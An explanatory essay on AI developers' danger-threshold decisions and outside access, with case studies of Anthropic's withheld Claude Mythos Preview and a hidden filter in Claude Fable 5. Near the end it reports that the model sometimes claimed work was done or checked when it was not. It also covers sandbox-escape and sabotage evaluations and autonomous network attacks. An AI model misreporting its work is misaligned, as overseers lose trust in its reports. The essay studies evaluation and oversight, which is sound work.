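# AI developers' danger-threshold decisions and outside scrutiny of their models

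## How a danger threshold becomes a reason to limit outside access

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their developers test new models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Many of these companies have published rules for what they will do when they find such an ability. The rules usually call for tighter control over who can use the model, and they let the company itself decide whether the model has the ability. A developer that judges its own model dangerous can therefore reduce the number of people who can test that judgement.

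A developer could use a danger finding, knowingly or not, to keep critics away from its models. Developers can answer that nobody should give a model that can break into critical software to everyone who asks. The dispute became practical in 2026, when developers began to hold back models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a document published by an AI developer that names dangerous levels of ability in advance and sets out the safeguards to apply if a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve companies that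 had one by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one.

Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, named in advance, at which the developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, compares these with other kinds of threshold. A threshold on computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms let a smaller training run produce a dangerous model. A threshold on risk itself, such as the probability of a given number of deaths, would be the most direct, but AI has no accident records comparable to those aviation regulators use to estimate risk. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. The Forum still lists, among its open questions,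 how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. High models need strong safeguards before release. Critical models also need them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards. Words like "reasonably" and "many" leave room for argument. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary,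 calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

A threshold determination is the decision that a model has, has not, or may have crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests, for which it sets warning scores in advance. Staff run the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available tools for drawing out its abilities. They write up the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside specialists. The scores alone do not decide the outcome, because the determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

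The panel makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions. The company's leadership also appoints the panel's members and can act without the panel. A board committee may review a decision, and the board may reverse it.

The process differs in detail at other developers. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, usually after tests on a version of the model without safety measures. Meta has no fixed set of tests for every model. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* read an earlier version of Anthropic's policy as having the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve or reject the case that a model fell short of a threshold. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify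 in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. The threshold for automated AI research, for example, is met if Anthropic determines that its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled for reasons plausibly connected with automation. Anthropic adds that third parties would ideally judge whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

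Tests rarely show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not find the right way to draw it out, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A "cannot rule out" determination treats a threshold as crossed because the evidence does not exclude it. Under this approach, a developer tightens controls unless it has proof that the model is not dangerous. Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* likewise let a model keep the lighter safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI used the phrase "cannot rule out" about Astra, then an unreleased model, because the model's preliminary cyber results were too strong for the company to exclude the Critical level.

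A developer can reach the opposite judgement on similar evidence. In February, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its public log of policy changes that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. The company acknowledged in the same entry that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### The outsiders and what they can see

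Independent scrutiny means testing or review by people the developer neither employs nor directs. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI, often test models before release. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do so under contract with the developer. Academics mostly have to apply for special access or work with the commercial product. Ordinary users see only the product, whose refusals and filters can hide the underlying model's capabilities.

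Outside evaluators who get access to a model may still have little time to test it. UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Their paper sorts outside access by how deeply evaluators can reach into the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have, and then defines three access levels.

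| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Black-box: send queries and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning; use versions without refusals; switch filters off | Grey-box: everything in AL1, plus further training on the evaluator's own data and the probabilities behind each output | White-box: everything in AL2, plus full access to the model's internal calculations and its safety filters |
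| Information | Instructions built into the product, topics in the training data, statements about internal test results, details of safeguards | Adds detailed test methods and settings used in the product | Adds full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

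Even AL1 includes safeguards-off access, which paying customers do not get. It lets testers measure a model's full abilities with its refusals and filters removed. Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly provide AL2 today, but they know of no outside evaluator who has had white-box access to a closed commercial model.

In the bottom row of the table, Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the deepest access to the models whose abilities have jumped furthest. Those models are also the most likely to have crossed a danger threshold, so developers have the most reason to restrict access to them. The two aims can coexist if a few vetted evaluators get deep access while the public gets little, but the outcome then depends heavily on who does the vetting.

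Developers could already use their terms of use to exclude researchers, without any danger finding, as a 2024 open letter shows. In it, Shayne Longpre and other researchers called for a safe harbour, a commitment that researchers would not lose their accounts or face legal action for good-faith testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites that call and reports that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that people who probe models risk losing it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) backed safe harbours for outside evaluators in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested. A threshold determination gives developers a second ground for exclusion, which is much harder to object to in public than a breach of the terms of use.

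### The worry in four premises

The worry about danger findings rests on four premises:

1. The developer makes the threshold determination.
2. The determination governs who gets access to the model.
3. The developer gains when critics lose access.
4. Outsiders without access cannot check the determination.

If all four premises hold, a developer has a motive and a means to shield a model from criticism by calling it dangerous, and its critics cannot show that it has done so. This does not mean that any developer has actually done this, and each premise faces a serious objection.

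Developers decide whether their models have crossed a danger threshold, but others have some oversight of that decision. OpenAI's board can overrule its chief executive. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports, and it has a say in choosing the reviewers. There is also a practical reason to leave the first decision with the developer, which has the unreleased model, the training records and the staff who know how to get the most out of the model. An outsider who had to decide in the first week would mostly be guessing. Both points are valid, but the checks tend to start only when the company or a body close to it starts them. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it judges that a release warrants them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes a requirement for independent review in Anthropic's February 2026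 policy that applies to "highly capable" models, a very high bar, when Anthropic itself judges that it has significantly redacted the report.

A developer can decide that a model has crossed a danger threshold without limiting who can use it. OpenAI lists several ways to guard a High model against malicious users: it can train the model to refuse, monitor use and cut off abusers, or give the model only to people it trusts. A developer that relies on refusals and monitoring can release the model to everyone. OpenAI also says that it may seek outside stress-testing of its safeguards, particularly for models above High, so crossing a threshold can lead to more scrutiny.

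A developer can have strong security reasons for restricting access. Charnock and colleagues, who favour wider access, describe several risks. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to help carry out a cyberattack. Thorough testing of safety filters produces a list of their weak points, which attackers would want. Deep technical access can let an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model, and evaluators who work for several companies may carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think that leaks are unlikely and that most of the risk can be managed with tools other industries use, such as supervised reading rooms, non-disclosure agreements, and remote interfaces that never hand over the model itself. That view is reasonable for trade secrets but less reassuring for a model that can run attacks on its own, because a single failure might be enough to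 cause serious harm.

A finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold does not force a developer to exclude anyone, though some exclusion is justified. But the developer that made the finding also chooses the safeguard. If it chooses to restrict access, it will typically set up a trusted-access programme, in which it decides who may use the model or its restricted functions. Under Anthropic's October 2024 plan, the company would vet partners who needed adjusted safeguards, considering their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their use was. A university group that needed such an adjustment would have to pass this vetting even if its last paper had embarrassed the company.

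The idea that developers gain from all this is the weakest of the four premises, because declaring that a model has crossed a danger threshold restricts what the developer can do. A High finding obliges OpenAI to build safeguards and satisfy itself that they work before it can release the model. A Critical finding can stop development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the evidence about Astra and a security incident added urgency to the company's work on safeguards throughout training. A company that only wanted to get rid of a critic could close the critic's account. Losing outside testers would also hurt the company, since they find mistakes that staff miss and their approval carries weight with governments and customers.

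These drawbacks should deter a developer from falsely claiming that a model has crossed a danger threshold. They do much less to make the developer even-handed about access after a genuine crossing, because it already faces them by then and denying a particular critic access adds no more. Adan and colleagues draw on the scholar Meredith Whittaker's account of researchers who depend on industry resources and feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access. A developer benefits from that reticence whether or not it intended to cause it.

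The same costs also create the opposite incentive, to avoid declaring a crossing. A developer racing its rivals saves time and money if it concludes that its model falls just short of the threshold. The developers' frameworks reflect this pressure. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, provided that it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic explains the 2026 rewrite of its framework partly by the fear that, if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Failing to declare a crossing may well be a worse error than declaring one wrongly, since it puts a dangerous model into general use with light safeguards. This risk is a reason to want outside testers even if no one suspects developers of secrecy, and Charnock and colleagues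 expect better access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms.

Outsiders without access still have some ways to check a developer's decision. They can read the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and decisions on a model at release. They can compare the model with a rival's, or wait to see what happens when people use it. Most importantly, they can rely on the testers who kept their access. If UK AISI has examined a model thoroughly, it may not matter much that a hundred academics have not. This is probably the best reply to the worry about limited access, but its strength depends on how freely those testers can work. Adan and colleagues ask whether evaluators can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, keep working from one release to the next, and run hostile tests without risking their access. An evaluator who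 doesn't meet these conditions may be able to confirm a finding but not to contradict it. Published documents are an even weaker check. OpenAI may redact its disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety, and Meta may do so to protect trade secrets. Even METR, which had privileged access to an OpenAI model, had to accept the company's assurance that internal results did not contradict METR's.

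### What a declaration reveals on its own

Outsiders learn little from a declaration alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose developers build 100 models, 20 of which cross a danger threshold, and they declare all 20. Because their tests are imperfect, they also declare 10% of the other 80, or 8 models. Of the 28 declarations, 20 are true, or 71%. Now suppose the developers adopt a "cannot rule out" standard, which raises the share of the 80 they declare from 10% to 40%, or 32 models. Even if every developer acts in good faith, only 20 of the 52 declarations are now true, or 38%.

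The "cannot rule out" standard may still be the right one, even though it produces 24 extra false alarms in the example. The ordinary standard happens to miss nothing there, but a real developer could not know that beforehand. Catching a single crossing that the tests would otherwise have missed would justify the extra false alarms if a miss does more than 24 times the damage of a false alarm. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so a miss could easily do that much damage.

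Two hypothetical developers each declare that 52 of their 100 models cross the danger threshold, including all 20 that actually do. The cautious developer declares a crossing whenever its tests leave doubt, while the strategic one chooses its 32 false alarms to serve its own interests. An outsider who learns only that a model was declared over the threshold learns nothing about which developer made it, because both make declarations at the same rate.

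Knowing which models critics plan to study helps a little in telling a cautious developer from a strategic one. Suppose critics plan to study 10 of the 20 models that cross the threshold and 40 of the 80 that do not. The cautious developer declares 26 of those 50 models over the threshold. The strategic one, which puts all its false alarms among those 50, declares 42. So when a developer declares a model that critics were about to study, the odds that the developer is strategic rise by a factor of 42/26, or about 1.6, which is weak evidence. The pattern would become plain over a hundred models, but real developers make only a few determinations a year. Critics are also drawn to the most capable models, which are the most likely to cross a threshold, so an honest developer would show some of the same pattern. Telling honest caution from strategy requires looking at the evidence the developer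 had and at how the developer treated people who wanted to check that evidence.

Four questions get at this in any particular case:

- Who decided? A chief executive, a board and a government have different reasons to err, and err in different directions.
- On what published evidence? Readers can dispute test results that a developer sets against criteria it fixed beforehand. They can do little with a bare statement that a model is too dangerous.
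- Who kept access, and at what level? It matters whether known critics are among them, and whether the developer chose them after the finding or was bound by an access floor, a minimum of outside access, promised in advance, that a threshold determination cannot reduce.
- Who could appeal? A researcher who loses access, or a tester who thinks the finding is wrong in either direction, needs someone other than the developer to hear the complaint.

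## Claude Mythos Preview: a withheld model and claims outsiders could not check

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a large language model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to make it generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported that it could find zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers, and could often turn them into working attacks with little human help. Because attackers as well as defenders could use this ability, Anthropic gave the model only to organisations it had selected, for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Apart from a few outside testers, everyone else had to judge the danger from what Anthropic and its partners published.

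### How Project Glasswing chose its members

The first partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, for a total of about 50, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They came from over 15 countries and from industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare.

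Anthropic selected members by the importance of the software they had to defend. At launch it referred to systems that make up "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface", according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’*. For most of the members that joined in June, it estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Selecting members by the importance of their software is a sensible way to get the worst flaws repaired first, but it leaves out people who want to study the model itself. For example, a university group that doubts Anthropic's claims is unlikely to maintain software that 100 million people depend on. In June, Anthropic did name safety testers among the groups it would prioritise next.

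There is a good security case for keeping the list of users short. Automated monitors look for misuse by Glasswing members, but Anthropic does not block their requests, even for help with exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. Someone who stole a member's account could therefore do real damage. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), also said that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop the public from misusing such a model.

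In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge. What Comes Next May Push Us Beyond*, the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that the largest software vendors should patch first, but objected that fifty companies cannot replace the expertise of a whole research community. He argued that models like Mythos work best on the widely used software that fills their training data, and worst on medical devices, industrial controls or regional banking systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing knowledge and direct the model at systems that Anthropic's engineers cannot audit. Schneier wanted structured access for academics and specialists so that defenders would find the flaws in such systems before attackers did. The June expansion brought in some of the industries he had in mind, though still mainly as owners of code that needs protecting.

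### A decision outside Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's own frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model. The company says so in a footnote to the system card. It did assess Mythos Preview against the framework's thresholds, with these results:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed this threshold, and applied strong filters.
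- **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement.
- **Automated research.** It judged that the model had not crossed this one either, with less confidence than for any earlier model.
- **Sabotage by a model with wide access inside an organisation.** The threshold applied, as it had to some earlier models. Anthropic rated the risk very low but higher than before.

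Overall, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. It reported the hacking results in a separate section and did not measure them against any threshold.

The most prominent restriction of the spring thus involved no decision about a danger threshold. Outsiders had no preset criterion against which to dispute the hacking results, and Anthropic set no precise condition for lifting the restriction. In May it promised a general release once it had developed "far stronger safeguards", but did not say how strong they had to be or who would judge them. Still, a framework cannot list every danger in advance. A company that noticed a serious danger and released the model anyway, because no rule forbade it, would deserve more blame than Anthropic does.

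The framework did oblige Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a much stronger model changed its earlier assessment of risk. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* accuses the company of missing its own deadline. Anthropic also published a redacted risk report on Mythos Preview and promised to show the redacted passages to some external reviewers, who would comment on whether the redactions were justified. That report covers the risk that a model sabotages the organisation using it, so the reviewers would not be examining the hacking claims that led Anthropic to withhold the model.

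### The missing error rate

At launch, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, pointed out that the thousands figure appeared in the company's launch posts but not in the system card. The card's cybersecurity section contains no count of zero-days and no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that are not real.

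The closest thing to an error rate available in April came from security contractors, who reviewed 198 findings and agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Schneier called this impressive but incomplete, because nobody outside knew how many false alarms the model had raised before filtering. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model raises 220 alarms, nearly all real, and another raises 20,000, nearly all false. If staff send reviewers the 198 most convincing alarms from each, both models could score 89%, even though the first could work almost unattended and the second would need a team of experts to sort its output. Schneier's concern was reasonable, since independent researchers had found that similar models which catch nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in correct code.

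A large count of attacks could also mislead, because many attacks can exploit the same flaw. Schneier cites 181 working attacks that Mythos Preview built from flaws in the Firefox browser, against two for Anthropic's previous flagship. The Anthropic system card describes a formal version of this task, which left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains attacks. Almost every successful run in that version relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

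Anthropic had a strong reason to withhold details. According to Scientific American, 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched in April, and a description of an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But Anthropic could publish an overall error rate without helping them, and in May it released figures from its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Findings in open-source software, May 2026 | Number |
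| --- | --- |
| All vulnerabilities reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Those the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical findings that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked findings that were real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Checked findings confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking. The false-positive rate was about 9%, which is low and answers a good part of Schneier's question. Davi Ottenheimer, the author of flyingpenguin, replied that reviewers had checked only 28% of the findings rated high or critical, and about 8% of all findings. Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings rated high or critical would prove to be so, assuming that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. The number would be 1,094 if all the unchecked ones were wrong and 5,544 if all were right. The true number is probably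 much closer to Anthropic's estimate than to either extreme, unless the reviewers began with the most promising cases.

The May figures also suggest that the April sample made the model's severity ratings look more accurate than they were. Reviewers agreed with 89% of the ratings in April, but in the larger May sample they confirmed 69% of the high or critical ratings it gave to real flaws. These percentages measure slightly different things, but the gap is wide enough to support Schneier's caution about the April figure.

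Early public reports from people who used the model on their own code varied, and some were unfavorable to Anthropic. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer said publicly that he saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

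### What UK AISI could confirm

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received the model early and ran its own tests, which it described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 linked steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over entirely. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on isolated expert-level hacking tasks, none of which a model could complete before April 2025.

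These results show that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

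Because UK AISI had access to Mythos Preview, the public got results from a tester that, unlike Anthropic, had no product to sell. The institute published the model's failures as well as its successes, and later published results for a rival model that made Mythos Preview look less exceptional. But its tests measured only how well the model attacked prepared targets. They did not show whether the thousands of reported vulnerabilities were real, how many false alarms the model also raised, or whether 50 was the right number of partners. Other researchers could not repeat the tests without access to the model.

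UK AISI could also test only the versions that Anthropic gave it. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one that Glasswing members received on 7 April. UK AISI's first results came from testing before the launch, and it gained access to a newer version only afterwards. The independent evidence available in April therefore probably understated how capable the model that partners were already using was. UK AISI and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, later lost access to newer models.

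A few other outsiders tested the model before launch, including METR and Epoch AI. Anthropic also summarised tests of the model's hacking ability by external partners, who found that it could not break out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. Several testers using different methods give better assurance than one, but a reader who has only the developer's summary has to trust that it is complete.

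### A comparable model on general release

On 30 April, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that UK AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. On the institute's hardest isolated tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 initially completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, listed GPT-5.5's score as 3 of 10, the same as Mythos Preview's in April.

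Withholding a model protects the public only while attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere. Based on these scores alone, Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a head start of about three weeks. The scores also show how much discretion developers have, because two companies' models did about equally well in the same government tests, but one company withheld its model and the other sold it.

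The comparison changed when UK AISI tested the newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No other model had completed Cooling Tower. Ten attempts are too few for a precise ranking, because a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Epoch AI therefore combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It estimated that the stronger Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in AI hacking ability, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5.

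On this evidence, Anthropic had better grounds for caution than the first comparisons suggested, although outsiders learned this only in May and June. Two models with equal test scores may also pose different risks once released because of their filters. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no cyber catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it covers only a few weeks and a model that was probably weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

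Anthropic never expected the restriction to last. In June it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and it presented Glasswing as a way to repair important software before then. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. With repairs this slow, even a short delay is of some use to defenders. A short delay is also easier to justify to researchers than an open-ended one, but Anthropic had not said how long this one would last.

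### The marketing charge and the precedent of GPT-2

Some critics thought Anthropic made the danger claims to sell its product. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian that Anthropic had not substantiated its claims, according to the news site Claw Times. She called the launch "a marketing post with purposely vague language that obscures evidence" and suggested it might help the company attract investment without scrutiny. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* made the same charge, based on the 198 reviews. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport proposed discounting almost everything AI companies say about their own models.

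A company can benefit from warning that its model is dangerous. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the announcement was a public relations success "if nothing else", and Martin remarked that predicting calamity rarely costs an organisation money. But withholding a model means giving up sales to everyone outside the programme. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus credited Anthropic with admirable restraint, but also quoted a friend who thought it impossible to separate real concern from fear used as marketing. Anthropic could have had both motives, and outsiders have no good way to measure either, though they can still ask whether the claims were true.

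The claims about building exploits have held up well, as Epoch AI's index shows. The claims about finding flaws are harder to judge. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search for flaws, and Epoch AI could not tell how much an older model would have found with the same money. The security company AISLE reported that even some small public models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw that has already been announced is presumably easier than discovering it, so this does not show that those models could have found the flaws themselves.

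People who worked with the model or followed it closely tended to describe a smaller advance than the headlines did. In The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), an unnamed source said that the model could find more than earlier models could, and with simpler instructions, which lowers the skill an operator needs. An executive at Cisco, a Glasswing partner, valued the model's speed and its help in reducing false alarms. Anthropic therefore had more than the mere sales pitch it was accused of having. But its critics were right that in April the company asked the public to accept more than it had shown.

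Many of them remembered GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI said in 2019 was too dangerous to release. *Mythical monster* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's research director at the time and insisted that the world needed time to prepare. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. In February 2019 it published a small version and kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. It released larger versions in May and August, and gave the full model to a few research partners, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute, to study how people might misuse it. In November it published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

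OpenAI's alarm over GPT-2 in 2019 proved excessive, which is a reason to be sceptical when a developer calls its own model dangerous. But the GPT-2 case is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, because the concern about the newer model had much more support. For GPT-2, OpenAI had samples of fluent text and a forecast of how people might use it. By the end of May 2026, Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found while testing Mythos Preview, and a government institute had watched the model take over a simulated network.

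OpenAI completed its staged release of GPT-2 after nine months, and anyone could then download the full model and test whether OpenAI had been right. Anthropic keeps its models on its own systems and sells access to them, so even a general release would not let outsiders download the model and do the same. On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block it from high-risk work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. The public could now use a model of this class, but a researcher who wanted to check how dangerous its hacking abilities were still needed Anthropic's permission.

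## Claude Fable 5: limits on AI researchers that they could not see

Users saw a notice when they triggered most of Claude Fable 5's filters, but not when they triggered the one for requests for help with building frontier language models. Instead, they got a deliberately weakened answer that looked like an ordinary one. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Researchers protested, and within about two days of the model's release on 9 June 2026, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the filter visible.

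### What the system card announced

Anthropic wrote in the original card that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as those involving pretraining software (pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training), infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and machine learning chip design. Anthropic has since revised the card, but Willison (2026) copied out the original paragraph.

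The paragraph named three methods. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before the model processed it. It could use steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. Or it could apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of values. The user would get no notice, and Fable 5 would not pass the request to another model. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

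When a filter for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user could see that this had happened. Anthropic also had a visible measure against distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them to copy its abilities. By contrast, the hidden limit applied to people who wanted Fable 5's advice on building their own models.

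Press reports mixed up the filters. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, for example, described Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, which combines the secrecy of one filter with the fallback of the others. The difference matters to anyone testing the model. Other people had measured the abilities of Opus 4.8, which would have produced any rerouted answer, but no outsider had knowingly tested the altered Fable 5 that produced the weakened ones.

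### A limit without a threshold behind it

In the revised card, Anthropic says it worried about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. The worry came from Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). The report rated the risk from automated research as very low, and called the dynamics of acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its finding that risks were low overall.

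Anthropic's framework contains a threshold for automated AI research, but the company decided that Mythos 5, the less restricted form of the model, had not crossed it. Anthropic based this decision mainly on the experience of its own staff, who had used the model heavily and did not think it was close to replacing them. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, the company found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or checked when it was not. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, though it withheld some of the measurements for competitive reasons.

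METR gave this conclusion modest support. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

Anthropic restricted help with AI development while holding that its threshold for AI research had not been reached. These positions are compatible because a model that cannot replace a research department can still save a rival a lot of work. Anthropic reported that AI was already speeding up its own staff, mostly in engineering, which includes work on pretraining software and training infrastructure.

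| Field | Anthropic's finding about the model | Limit on Fable 5 at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | In the lower of two risk tiers | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Treated as able to help with known weapons; below the threshold for novel ones, but less clearly than earlier models | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Frontier language-model development | Below the threshold for automated research; severity of speeding up rivals uncertain | Hidden weakening of answers |

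Anthropic also went further than its thresholds required in biology, where it restricted advanced research help although it judged that the model could not yet replace the experts needed to create novel weapons. In this case, however, it published trials that readers could examine. In one, two of three teams of general biologists working with the model outperformed all three teams that included specialists. Anthropic also announced a trusted-access programme for vetted biologists.

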